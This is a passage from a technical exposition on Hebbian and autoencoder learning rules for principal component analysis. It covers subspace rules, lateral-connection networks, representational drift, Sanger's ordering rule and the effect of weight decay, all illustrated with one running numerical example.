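ηyᵢ(xⱼ − W₁ⱼy₁ − W₂ⱼy₂ − ... − Wₖⱼyₖ),

so it depends on the outputs of all the other neurons and on their weights from the same input. A synapse has no obvious access to either.

When the units are turned by 45 degrees and the input is (3, 2, 1), the first neuron contributes 2.5 to the reconstruction of the first input and the second neuron contributes 0.5. Together these equal the input of 3, so the weight from the first input to the first neuron does not change. If the update used only the information available at the connection's two ends, it would leave out the second neuron's 0.5 and the weight would grow. Pehlevan and colleagues note that a second layer of neurons can supply the missing information using local rules, but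 they consider the extra layer a drawback. Two other solutions keep a single layer.

### Matching similarities with lateral connections

Pehlevan and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error with a different objective. They asked for outputs whose pairwise similarities, measured by dot products, match those of the inputs:

minimize the sum over all pairs of inputs s and t of (xₛ·xₜ − yₛ·yₜ)².

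With k outputs, projecting the inputs onto the principal subspace gives the best match. In the running example, the squared mismatch between input and output dot products, averaged over pairs of independent inputs, is 1 when the outputs keep the components in the principal plane and 16 when they keep those along u1 and u3. But rotating all the outputs together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the objective has the same rotational symmetry as the subspace rule.

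To obtain a learning rule, they let the inputs arrive one at a time and chose only the current output, leaving all earlier ones as they were. For a long stream of inputs, the best output satisfies

y = Bx − My,

where B holds the feedforward weights from the inputs and M holds the weights of lateral connections between the neurons. The neurons adjust their activity until this equation holds, so the layer's overall encoder is W = (I + M)⁻¹B. The weights then change by

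change in Bᵢⱼ = yᵢ(xⱼ − Bᵢⱼyᵢ)/Dᵢ and change in Mᵢⱼ = yᵢ(yⱼ − Mᵢⱼyᵢ)/Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the running total of yᵢ². Both have the form of Oja's rule for a single neuron, and both use only quantities available at the connection or in the receiving neuron. The feedforward rule is Hebbian. The lateral rule is anti-Hebbian, because M enters the output with a minus sign, so neurons that are active together come to inhibit each other.

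This works for the rotated units too. When the units are the principal components, their outputs are uncorrelated and the lateral weights are zero. When they are turned by 45 degrees, each lateral weight is the covariance divided by the variance, −2.5/6.5, or about −0.38. The weight is negative because the neurons tend to have opposite outputs, and a negative lateral weight is excitatory. The feedforward weights become about (0.98, 0.44, 0) and (−0.98, 0.44, 0), and the overall encoder again has rows w1 and w2. In both networks, the weights stay the same on average.

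Pehlevan and colleagues proved that in any stationary state the rows of the encoder are orthonormal and span the same subspace as some set of k eigenvectors, and that the state is stable only if these are the top k. In their analysis, small disturbances that spoil the orthonormality die away, while those that rotate the neurons within the subspace neither grow nor shrink. The analysis assumed that the network reaches a stationary state. In their simulations, with 64 inputs and four neurons, the network reached one on 40 random data sets and found the subspace faster than two earlier networks.

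*Global stability of a Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network for principal subspace learning* (Lipshutz and Lipshutz, 2026) proves convergence for a later version of the network, in which M includes each neuron's connection to itself and the encoder is M⁻¹B. The theorem covers the averaged equations in the limit of infinitely small steps. It requires a positive definite covariance (no direction with zero variance), a gap between sₖ and sₖ₊₁, and feedforward and lateral weights that learn at the same speed. From almost all initial weights, the encoder's rows then converge to an orthonormal basis of the principal subspace.

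The proof divides learning into two phases. In the first, the squared size of BBᵀ − M², which is zero exactly when the encoder's rows are orthonormal, shrinks as e^(−8t) for any data. In the second, the orthonormal rows turn more slowly towards the principal subspace. In simulations with four inputs and two neurons, the step-by-step algorithm showed the same two phases until random fluctuations stopped the rows from getting any closer to orthonormal.

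Assuming equal learning speeds is restrictive, and Lipshutz and Lipshutz concede that it may not be biologically realistic. Other researchers have proved convergence in the opposite limit, where the lateral weights adapt much faster than the feedforward ones, but convergence between these two cases is still only conjectured. Even where the weights converge, convergence does not determine a unique set of units. For any solution B and M, the weights QB and QMQᵀ are another solution, so the possible end states again form a family with k(k − 1)/2 dimensions.

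### One signal for every synapse

The other solution keeps the plain Hebbian product and multiplies it by a single number that reaches every synapse. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule, because each change depends on the activity at the two ends of the connection and on a shared signal. Takuya Isomura and Taro Toyoizumi proposed one for PCA in 2018:

change in W = ηg yxᵀ, with g = ½(‖x‖² − ‖y‖² − average of ‖x‖² − ‖y‖²).

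When the encoder's rows are orthonormal, ‖x‖² − ‖y‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The signal g is then positive for inputs that the layer reconstructs worse than average, and the layer learns from them in the Hebbian direction. For inputs that it reconstructs better than average, g is negative and the changes reverse.

Isomura and Toyoizumi proved that their rule is equivalent to the subspace rule for normally distributed inputs. Yamada (2026), in *A Frame-Theoretic Criterion for Three-Factor Learning Rules*, considers their choice of g heuristic and derives it from the subspace rule. The derivation treats the matrices xxᵀ − C, one for each input, as building blocks and asks what multiple of each to use so that their average produces the desired change in the weights. In general the answer involves inverting a large matrix. If one first multiplies the subspace rule by C on the right,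 however, the inverse cancels and the required multiple is exactly g. The average change under the three-factor rule is therefore

WC(I − WᵀW)C.

If C is invertible, this is zero exactly when the subspace rule's change is zero, so the two rules have the same fixed points. Yamada shows only that their stability matches at fixed points where the subspace rule's response to small disturbances is given by a symmetric matrix. The equivalence also depends on the inputs being normally distributed. For other inputs, the shared signal would need a correction that depends on their fourth-order statistics.

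The rotational freedom does not depend on that assumption. The shared signal g depends on the outputs only through ‖y‖², which a rotation preserves, so rotating all the neurons together rotates their weight changes by the same amount. In the running example, g is ½(x3² − 1) both for the principal components and for the units turned by 45 degrees, so it depends only on x3, the part of the input that both layers discard.

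## Hebbian networks that keep learning under noise

Under the averaged learning equations, a Hebbian layer settles on one rotation of its units. If its synapses are noisy and it continues to learn, the units keep rotating within the principal subspace, while the subspace barely moves. This may explain why some neurons in the brain change what they respond to even though the animal's behaviour stays the same.

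### Neurons that change their tuning

Many neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus, are place cells. Each fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain* describes an experiment in which six mice ran through the same virtual environment on five consecutive days. Of the 391 place cells identified on the first day, only 164 had the same fields on the fifth. The research paper, *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), reports that differences in behaviour or in the sensory environment did not detectably change the rate of drift.

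Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Neurons gradually change their responses while the conditions and the animal's performance stay the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes drift from learning and forgetting, which change performance, and from fluctuations that return to where they began. Researchers have also found drift in the parietal, visual, auditory and olfactory cortex.

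### A Hebbian network with noisy synapses

Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, proposed that drift occurs when many codes are equally good and noise moves the network among them. They used the similarity-matching network with feedforward weights B, lateral weights M and encoder W = M⁻¹B, and added noise to every update:

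change in B = η(yxᵀ − B) + noise and change in M = η(yyᵀ − M) + noise.

The noise is independent for every connection and every step, with mean zero and variance ησ².

In a simulation with ten inputs and three neurons, the network learned the principal subspace and continued to project its inputs onto that subspace accurately. The code for each input kept changing, but the dot products between the codes of different inputs were almost identical 50,000 steps later because all the codes had rotated together.

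The same thing happens in the running example if the two units start as the principal components and noise gradually turns them within the principal plane.

| Units turned by | Code for (3, 2, 1) | Code for (3, 0, 0) | Dot product of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | 9 |
| 45° | (3.54, −0.71) | (2.12, −2.12) | 9 |
| 90° | (2, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |

Unit 1 responds only to the first input at the start and only to the second by the end. A researcher recording from it would conclude that its tuning had changed completely, yet the similarity between the codes for the two inputs stays the same throughout. A downstream neuron that used unit 1 to read the first input would now get the second instead. Qin and colleagues therefore think that neurons reading a drifting code must keep adjusting their synapses, but how the brain might do this is an open question.

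### Why noise accumulates along the symmetry

Noise pushes the weights in every direction, but learning corrects only some of the errors. If noise tilts a unit out of the principal plane, changes its length, or leaves the two units no longer perpendicular, the average update pushes the weights back. If noise rotates both units together within the plane, the result is another solution, so learning doesn't reverse the rotation, and the next random rotation starts from the new angle.

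A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let θ be the angle through which both units have turned together, and r the angle by which each has tilted towards the other. Near a solution, each step changes them as follows:

new θ = θ + noise and new r = (1 − 2η)r + noise.

The noise in both equations has variance v. After t steps the variance of θ is tv, which grows without limit, as in any random walk. The variance of r levels off at about v/(4η), because learning removes a fraction 2η of the error at every step. With η = 0.01, the variance of r stays near 25v, while the variance of θ reaches 100,000v after 100,000 steps.

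Qin and colleagues also removed the symmetry by changing the lateral connections so that rotated solutions were no longer equally good. With the same noise and learning rule, the code then only fluctuated around a fixed point. A network that learns the individual principal components was also relatively stable under noise. In these models, then, noise causes lasting drift only if there is a family of equivalent solutions.

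### How fast the units turn

For the linear network, Qin and colleagues derived an approximate rotational diffusion constant:

D ≈ ¼ησ²(1/s1² + 1/s2² + ... + 1/sₖ²).

With two units, the variance of the angle θ after t steps is 2Dt. This formula assumes that the weights stay close to a solution and that successive turns are uncorrelated. It agreed well with the simulations.

In the running example, the sum in brackets is 1/81 + 1/16, or about 0.075. If η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, D is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so after 100,000 steps the units have typically turned by about 35 degrees. The angle between them typically stays within about one degree of a right angle.

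Drift is faster when the learning rate is higher or the synapses are noisier. It is slower when the input has more variance in the retained directions, because the weights are then larger and the same noise turns them less. When the units are the principal components, their feedforward weight vectors are 9u1 and 4u2. A random change of a given size turns the shorter vector more, so the noise in unit 2's connections accounts for over 80% of D. Doubling all the input variances would make the drift four times slower.

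### Drift from the data alone

Learning from one input at a time is noisy, even with perfectly reliable synapses. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* that this noise is enough to cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, extended the analysis to the subspace rule, the similarity-matching network and the linear autoencoder. The noise comes from the part of the input that the network has learned to discard.

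Suppose the units in the subspace rule are the first two principal components. The input (3, 2, 1) then changes unit 1's weights by (0, 0, 3η) and unit 2's by (0, 0, 2η), which tilts both units out of the principal plane. The inputs (3, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) cause no change, because the weights change only when an input has one part in the plane and another outside it. Learning soon corrects the tilt, but until then, further inputs can turn the units slightly within the plane, and nothing corrects those turns.

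The formula is simplest when the k retained directions all have variance 1 and the other m − k directions have a small variance s. If the synapses are also noisy, the code for an input in the retained subspace drifts at a total rate of about

η³s²(k − 1)(m − k)/8 + ησ²(k − 1)/4.

The η³ term comes from the data and the σ² term from the synapses. For an autoencoder with balanced encoder and decoder weights, the drift due to the data is a quarter as large.

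In theory, adding neurons affects the drift from each source of noise differently. Drift due to synaptic noise increases with k. Drift due to the data increases at first, because there are more ways to turn, but then falls to zero when k = m and nothing is discarded. Pashakhanloo saw this rise and fall in simulations on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 numbers each. The fall disappeared as he made the synapses noisier. He found no experiments that had examined how irrelevant stimuli affect drift in animals.

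Something similar may happen in large networks. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked 169 Python constructs in a language model and found that the neurons carrying them were still changing after two trillion tokens of training.

### Comparison with the hippocampus and parietal cortex

To model place cells, Qin and colleagues used neurons whose outputs cannot be negative. Each neuron then responds to a limited range of stimuli, its receptive field. Non-negativity removes the rotational symmetry of the code, but the stimuli can have their own symmetry. If the stimuli lie on a ring, for example, a single neuron's field is equally good anywhere on the ring, so the field's centre wanders. In the simplest case, its diffusion constant is about η²/2 + 8ησ², where the first term comes from the random order of the inputs and the second from synaptic noise. In a larger population,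 the fields cover the whole ring, and competition between neurons keeps them more evenly spaced than independent random walks would.

For the hippocampus, they fed the model simulated signals from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, and compared it with existing CA1 recordings from mice on a familiar straight track. In both the model and the mice, the fraction of cells with active place fields stayed constant, although individual cells gained and lost fields. The correlation between early and later population activity also declined in both cases. Over longer intervals, the shifts in field position in both came to resemble those produced by randomly reassigning fields among the cells.

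These similarities are weak evidence, because fields that wandered independently could produce much the same pattern. A better test is whether the fields move together. In data from 13 mice, fields close to each other tended to shift in the same direction from one day to the next, while distant fields tended to shift in opposite directions. The model reproduced this relationship, but independent random walks did not, even when Qin and colleagues matched the step sizes to the measured shifts. Correlations between the random walks' shifts stayed around zero at every distance.

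The comparison with the posterior parietal cortex used mice that ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and turned left or right according to a visual cue. The recordings were 1 day apart (five mice), 10 days apart (five mice) or 20 days apart (four mice). In both the model and the mice, longer intervals meant that more cells had shifted their peak response by a given distance, and individual cells gained or lost their tuning while the fraction of tuned cells stayed constant.

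Qin and colleagues chose the learning rate to match the amount of drift in the recordings, so the agreement in speed is not independent support for their model. The basic model would forget the task quickly if its synapses kept updating without task-related input, whereas mice remember tasks after weeks without practice. Qin and colleagues had to add a slower forgetting process to reproduce this retention.

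### Does drift preserve similarity?

The strongest support for a rotation comes from a preprint by Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They recorded over 110,000 neurons in six mice that ran through a figure-eight maze over 47 days. The average correlation between population codes fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most widely separated ones, but the drift was consistent with a rotation of the population code. The conditions were not perfectly constant, since the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session.

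In the same recordings, four regions of the cortex drifted at similar rates, and when one changed unusually quickly or slowly between sessions, the others tended to do the same. This remained true after Peters and colleagues controlled for shared changes in behaviour. Independent noise at each synapse would not produce such coordination, so the regions probably share some influence that speeds up or slows down their drift.

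The piriform cortex, which processes smells, is a counterexample. Qin and colleagues point out that drift there does not preserve the similarities between codes, although mice can retain a learned fear of a smell for at least two weeks. A rotation of the whole code cannot explain this drift.

### Other causes of drift

Some apparent drift may come from changes in behaviour. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eye movements of 14 adults who repeatedly viewed the same images over two to four weeks. Their gaze patterns differed more when the sessions were further apart, so their visual systems received slightly different input each time. But behaviour is unlikely to explain all drift. When Peters and colleagues statistically removed the influence of measured behaviour, the time constant of the decline rose only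 from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions.

Drift may also occur because new memories partly overwrite old ones. Devalle, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage*, argue that this makes drift inevitable, and fit a model of the process to long-term recordings from the mouse hippocampus. If overwriting causes drift, new experiences elsewhere should speed up drift in a familiar place. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that such experiences slowed drift instead, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

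In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, mice wore goggles that restricted what they saw to a narrow range of orientations. This biased the direction in which neurons' preferred orientations drifted, but did not affect the size of the drift. In the accompanying model, unstable synapses cause most of the drift, and Hebbian learning normally limits it. Unlike in the linear network, learning also affects the direction of drift, so the drift is not a free random walk.

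The most direct challenge to synaptic noise as the main cause of drift comes from GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026). In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, they inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus, upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. They also found that drift occurred mainly around the transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily during each one. Constant noise within CA1's own synapses would predict neither result. CA1 could still have many equally good codes, but much of what moves it between them seems to come from upstream, and at particular moments.

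## Sanger's rule: giving the units an order

The units of a Hebbian layer can drift within the principal subspace because the subspace rule is the same for every unit. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, numbered the units and changed the rule so that later units don't affect how earlier ones learn. Unit 1 then learns u1, unit 2 learns u2, and so on, with only the sign of each vector left undetermined.

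### One change to the subspace rule

Let wᵢ be the weight vector of unit i. For a single unit, the subspace rule is

change in wᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − y1w1 − y2w2 − ... − yₖwₖ).

Sanger's rule, which he called the generalized Hebbian algorithm, stops subtracting at unit i:

change in wᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − y1w1 − ... − yᵢwᵢ).

Unit i therefore learns from whatever units 1 to i have failed to reconstruct. In matrix form, the subspace rule changes W by η(yxᵀ − yyᵀW), and Sanger's rule changes it by

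η(yxᵀ − LT[yyᵀ]W),

where the mask LT replaces every entry above the diagonal with zero. With two units, yyᵀ has rows (y1², y1y2) and (y1y2, y2²), and the mask changes the first row to (y1², 0). Setting that one number to zero breaks the rotational symmetry, because masking a matrix and then rotating it generally gives a different result from rotating it and then masking it.

If the units in the running example start out rotated by 45 degrees, the subspace rule keeps them there on average. Sanger's rule drops unit 2's term from unit 1's update, so unit 1's average change becomes η(2.5, −2.5, 0)/√2, which turns it towards u1. With η = 0.01, one step takes it from (0.707, 0.707, 0) to (0.725, 0.689, 0), a turn of about 1.4 degrees. The mask does not change the last unit's update, so unit 2 stays in place during this step, as it would under the subspace rule. It starts to turn towards u2 in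 the next step because unit 1 has moved. After 100 steps, unit 1 is within half a degree of u1.

Each update still needs information from other units, but only from earlier ones. Sanger suggested a way to supply it locally. The units become active in order, and each one subtracts its contribution yᵢwᵢ from the input lines. If the units are the principal components and the input is (3, 2, 1), unit 1 outputs 3 and leaves (0, 2, 1), then unit 2 outputs 2 and leaves (0, 0, 1). Each connection changes in proportion to its unit's output and what remains on its input line. However, the inhibitory connections that do the subtracting need exactly the same weights as the forward ones and must change along with them.

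### Why each unit finds its own component

Sanger proved convergence by induction. No other unit affects unit 1, so it follows Oja's rule and converges to u1 or −u1. Suppose it has reached u1, and let unit 2 have weights (a1, a2, a3) and output variance q. Its average change is then

Cw2 − 9a1u1 − qw2,

so a1 changes at the rate −qa1, a2 at (4 − q)a2 and a3 at (1 − q)a3. The ratio a1/a2 shrinks as e^(−4t) and a3/a2 as e^(−3t), just as they would under Oja's rule with covariance diag(0, 4, 1). In effect, unit 2 applies Oja's rule to data from which unit 1 has removed u1, and the largest remaining variance lies along u2. Its length also approaches 1, so it ends at u2 or −u2. The same argument takes unit 3 to u3, and so on.

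In practice all the units learn at once, so the later ones start learning before the earlier ones have converged. Sanger handled this by writing each earlier weight vector as its eigenvector plus an error that shrinks to zero, then showing that the next unit still converges once those errors are negligible.

The proof assumes distinct, positive eigenvalues and random starting weights. It also requires bounded inputs, a cap on the size of the weights and a learning rate that falls to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite, such as 1/t. Then the weights converge to the ordered principal components with probability 1. Other arrangements can be fixed points without being stable. If unit 1's weights equal u2 and unit 2's equal u1, the weights don't change on average, but even a small disturbance sends unit 1 towards u1 or −u1, as with Oja's single neuron.

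For two units, this leaves four solutions, one for each choice of signs. These solutions are isolated points, so learning reverses small random rotations away from them. This is consistent with the relative stability that Qin and colleagues saw in a network that learns individual components.

### When two variances are equal or close

Sanger called the case of repeated eigenvalues a straightforward generalization. The units still converge, but their directions are no longer unique. Suppose the covariance is diag(4, 4, 1) and unit 1 starts at (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Its first two weights grow at the same rate, so it ends at about (0.89, 0.45, 0), and unit 2 ends at right angles to it in the plane of the first two coordinates. A different start gives a different pair. The mask still determines which unit learns first, but no single direction has the most variance. *Regularized linear autoencoders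 recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) assumes distinct eigenvalues for this reason.

When two variances are nearly equal, the solution is still unique, but learning is slow. With covariance diag(4.1, 4, 1) and η = 0.01, unit 1 takes about 4,600 steps to reduce its weight on u2 by a factor of 100 relative to its weight on u1. With the original variances of 9 and 4, it takes about 92 steps.

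Errors in the first few components also magnify the errors in those that later units learn. Sanger recommended standard matrix methods for anyone who needs all the components or high accuracy. *Dynamics of networks and applications* adds that his method converges very slowly for components with small eigenvalues and can give quite misleading results for them. A higher learning rate does not solve the problem, because it makes the estimates fluctuate.

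### Sanger's experiments

Sanger first used the rule to compress a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 grey levels. He divided it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and trained a layer with 64 inputs and 8 units on two passes through the image, or 2,048 blocks. He then gave more bits to the units with more variance, with five each for the first two, three for the third and two for each of the others. Each block needed 23 bits instead of 512, or 0.36 bits per pixel, and the variance of the error was 4.3% of the variance of the image. The same weights worked on a picture of a dog that he had not used for training. The error there was 2.3%, lower than before because he used more bits, 0.55 per pixel.

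Ordering the units has practical value. Sanger compared his result with that of Cottrell, Munro and Zipser, whose image-compression autoencoder also had eight hidden units. That network needed 150,000 training iterations, and its lowest rate was 0.625 bits per pixel. Its units had roughly equal variances, so there was no reason to give some of them more bits than others. The running example shows a related benefit when unit 2 is removed and the rest of the decoder stays the same. The reconstruction error rises to 5 for the principal components, but to 7.5 if the units are turned by 45 degrees.

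To test the rule on texture, Sanger made an image of 128 by 128 pixels from one texture of horizontal line segments and another of vertical ones. He trained four units on 1,000 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Unit 1 learned to average over the middle of a block. Units 2 and 3 learned to detect horizontal and vertical edges, and unit 4 learned to detect horizontal bars. Across the image, units 2, 3 and 4 each responded more strongly to one of the textures. Unit 1 had the most variance but responded equally to both.

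The third experiment concerned receptive fields in the visual system. Sanger generated 2,000 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, blurred them and faded them towards the edges. He then trained 16 units on them. With 4,096 inputs, C has almost 17 million entries, but the rule doesn't require computing it. Unit 1's weights resembled the receptive fields of cells in the retina, and those of units 3 and 6 resembled simple cells in the visual cortex. Many of the others matched no known receptive field in the primate visual cortex. Sanger said he had no evidence that the visual system learns in this way, and claimed only that a simple algorithm can produce such shapes.

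Sanger kept the learning rate fixed at a value between 0.01 and 0.1 in all three experiments, so the convergence theorem does not strictly apply to them.

### Other ways to separate the units

Rubner and Tavan instead built the order into the wiring. They used one-way lateral connections, so unit i receives the outputs of units 1 to i − 1 but sends nothing back. An anti-Hebbian rule adjusts these connections until the outputs are uncorrelated. Unit 1 again finds u1. Any unit uncorrelated with it must be at right angles to u1, so unit 2 finds u2, the direction of greatest remaining variance. Leen notes in *Dynamics of Learning in Recurrent Feature-Discovery Networks* that Kung and Diamantaras proposed a different learning rule for the same wiring.

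Units connected in both directions can also learn the principal components under some conditions. Földiák had simulated a network in which every pair of units was connected this way, and it generally did not find the principal components. Leen traced this to the lateral weights, which had no tendency to decay. With decay added, the principal components become a stable state, provided that inhibition is strong enough relative to the decay. In a simpler model, where lateral signals affect learning but not the outputs, the coupling strength must exceed 1/(s1 + s2), or 1/13 in the running example, and the lateral weights must adapt quickly enough. Even this simpler model has other stable states in which the units mix the components. Because two-way connections are the same for every unit, nothing determines which unit learns which component.

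Oja's weighted subspace rule uses neither a mask nor lateral connections. It gives each unit its own positive constant θᵢ:

change in wᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − θᵢ(y1w1 + ... + yₖwₖ)).

If every constant is 1, this is the subspace rule. If the constants differ, the layer can be stable only when its outputs are uncorrelated, and the unit with the smallest constant learns the component with the most variance. The weight vector of unit i has length 1/√θᵢ. With θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 2 in the running example, unit 1 ends at ±u1 and unit 2 at about ±0.71u2. Sanger mentions a related algorithm by Brockett that also works without the mask and can return the components in any desired order.

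Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *EigenGame*, instead turned PCA into a game in which each unit is a player with its own objective. Every weight vector has length 1, and unit i maximizes the utility

wᵢᵀCwᵢ − the sum over j < i of (wᵢᵀCwⱼ)²/(wⱼᵀCwⱼ).

This is the unit's variance minus a penalty for covariance with earlier units. If unit 1 is at u1 and unit 2 has weights (a, b, c), unit 2's utility is 9a² + 4b² + c² − 9a² = 4b² + c², which is greatest at ±u2. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The units turned by 45 degrees are not at an equilibrium, because unit 1 could raise its utility from 6.5 to 9 by moving to u1. Gemp and colleagues prove that the principal components are the only strict equilibrium, up to sign, if the top k eigenvalues are positive and distinct.

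Once the earlier units have converged, EigenGame's update is very close to Sanger's. But Gemp and colleagues prove that Sanger's update is not the gradient of any function. His rule therefore doesn't perform gradient descent on any loss, and the order comes entirely from the learning rule.

The order also matters in practice. If each unit is penalized for covariance with every other unit, earlier or later, the principal components are still an equilibrium, but Gemp and colleagues could not prove that they are the only one. On a test problem with 50 components, this version found at most one. The ordered version did much better, and when they made ten of the eigenvalues equal, it still found the components with larger and smaller eigenvalues.

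*A Linearly Convergent Algorithm for Distributed Principal Component Analysis* (2021) adapts the averaged form of Sanger's update to data spread over several machines, and *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) uses a truncated form of gradient descent inspired by Sanger's update. Nested dropout also imposes an order on the units of a linear autoencoder, as does the rotation-augmented gradient of Bao and colleagues.

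### Unique units need not be meaningful

Sanger's rule lets us say what unit 1 computes without knowing how training began. This removes one objection to interpreting single units, but it does not show that they correspond to anything in the world. The rule ranks directions by variance, which depends partly on the scale used to measure each input. If the third input in the running example were a length in centimetres, recording it in millimetres would raise its variance from 1 to 100. Unit 1 would then learn the third input and unit 2 the first, even though the objects had not changed.

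High variance can also be irrelevant to the question, as it was for unit 1 in the texture experiment. The noise images contained no objects or edges, yet some units still came to resemble edge detectors. Sanger points out that the eigenvectors are waves whenever the statistics of the data are the same at every position. In that case, we can infer little from their shape about what the images contain.

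Gemp and colleagues used EigenGame to find the top 32 components of the activity in ResNet-200, an image classifier, across about 1.2 million images with some 20 million activations each. The first component had little weight in the earliest layers, which they explained by saying that it should capture the variance that best separates the classes of image. That may be true of a trained classifier, whose later layers exist to separate classes, but EigenGame never uses the class labels, and nothing in its objective favours directions that separate the classes.

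A more basic problem is that covariance alone cannot reveal the causes behind the data. Suppose two independent causes, p and q, each with variance 1, produce the first two inputs of the running example:

x1 = 3(p + q)/√2 and x2 = 2(p − q)/√2.

The variances of x1 and x2 are still 9 and 4, and their covariance is still zero. Sanger's units converge to x1 and x2, up to sign, and each of these mixes the two causes equally. One of the equally good autoencoders described earlier has units that compute (x1/3 + x2/2)/√2 and (x2/2 − x1/3)/√2, which are p and −q. It recovers both causes, but its reconstruction error and the covariance of the data give no reason to prefer it.

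## Weight decay, unequal penalties and nested dropout

Sanger's rule puts the units in order by changing how they learn. Another approach is to change the objective so that networks with the same reconstruction error no longer all have the same loss. The most common change is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. An equal penalty on every weight prevents the units from being stretched or sheared freely but still lets them be rotated. Unequal penalties remove the rotations as well, and so does an objective that makes the first few units reconstruct the input by themselves. But gradient descent approaches the right rotation so slowly that training may stop long before reaching it.

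### A theorem that needed weight decay

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, aimed to compute principal components with standard neural-network software by training a linear autoencoder and then applying singular value decomposition to its decoder V. The decomposition gives k perpendicular directions in the input space (the left singular vectors of V) and the amount by which V stretches the code along each one (the singular values). Plaut stated as a theorem that the left singular vectors are the principal directions of the data.

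The experimental results were consistent with this. One network compressed each MNIST image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. The columns of its decoder matrix looked nothing like principal components, but the matrix's left singular vectors were approximately equal to the principal components, up to sign.

But the theorem is false for a plain linear autoencoder. In the running example, one of the equally good networks has code (5, 2) and decoder columns (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Its left singular vectors are about (0.85, −0.53, 0) and (0.53, 0.85, 0), 32 degrees from u1 and u2 respectively.

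Kunin and colleagues were surprised by the result, so they looked at Plaut's code and found that it used weight decay, which the paper mentions in one sentence as something that helped training. After corresponding with them, Plaut retracted the theorem. The revised paper calls the claim a hypothesis and notes that the earlier proof was wrong. Kunin and colleagues then proved that the recipe works when the network has weight decay.

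### What an equal penalty removes

With weight decay, the objective becomes

L(W, V) + λ(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An identity explains what this does to the symmetry:

‖W‖² + ‖V‖² = ‖V − Wᵀ‖² + 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of VW).

The last term depends only on the product VW, so it is the same for all networks that compute the same function. Their penalties can differ only through ‖V − Wᵀ‖², which is zero when the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. The sums of squared weights for the four networks in the earlier table are 4, 4, 6 and 13.4. Weight decay therefore rules out the network with code (5, 2) and the one with uncorrelated units of variance 1, but it cannot distinguish the principal components from the units turned by 45 degrees.

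Kunin and colleagues prove that V = Wᵀ at every point of zero slope, including saddles. A rotation turns W into QW and V into VQᵀ, which preserves this relationship and the size of the weights. The number of flat directions at the minimum therefore falls from k² to k(k − 1)/2, or from 100 to 45 for ten units. The remaining freedom to rotate the units is exactly that of the subspace rule.

The penalty has to act on the two matrices separately, because a penalty on their product, λ‖VW‖², is the same for every network that computes the same function, so all k² flat directions remain. Kunin and colleagues show that training a linear autoencoder to remove random noise from its inputs imposes this product penalty on average. This fits with Braun and colleagues' finding that robustness to input noise does not force hidden codes to reflect the task.

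### Balance during training

Gradient flow keeps D = WWᵀ − VᵀV constant when there is no penalty, but with the penalty D shrinks as e^(−4λt), so any initial imbalance between encoder and decoder decays to zero.

Small initial weights do not make this unnecessary, because D starts near zero but in practice does not stay there. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, show that training on small batches of data steadily enlarges the decoder relative to the encoder. The input (3, 2, 1), which tilted the units out of the principal plane under the subspace rule, tilts only the decoder columns in the autoencoder. The encoder's gradient is zero because the decoder columns start with no component along the error (0, 0, 1). Later steps correct the tilt but leave the decoder slightly larger relative to the encoder.

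For normally distributed inputs, the variance along each principal direction, multiplied by the total variance the network discards, drives the decoder's growth in that direction. The decoder therefore grows faster along u1 than along u2. If the weights start out balanced, this difference could in principle make the decoder's singular vectors informative even without a penalty, at least for a while. The growth stops when the squared decoder lengths reach about 2/(ηs1), because longer weights would make gradient descent unstable, and by then the lengths have levelled out.

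### Shrinkage, and why the singular vectors work

Weight decay also changes what the network computes. Suppose the network reproduces a fraction p of the input's component along a direction with variance s. The error along that direction is s(1 − p)², and by the identity above the penalty is at least 2λp. Their sum is lowest at

p = 1 − λ/s,

or at p = 0 if λ is larger than s. With λ = 1 in the running example, the network reproduces 8/9 of the first input and 3/4 of the second. Stronger penalties shrink everything further, and directions whose variance is below λ disappear from the reconstruction.

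As long as λ is smaller than sₖ, the optimal decoder is

V = U diag(√(1 − λ/s1), ..., √(1 − λ/sₖ)) Qᵀ,

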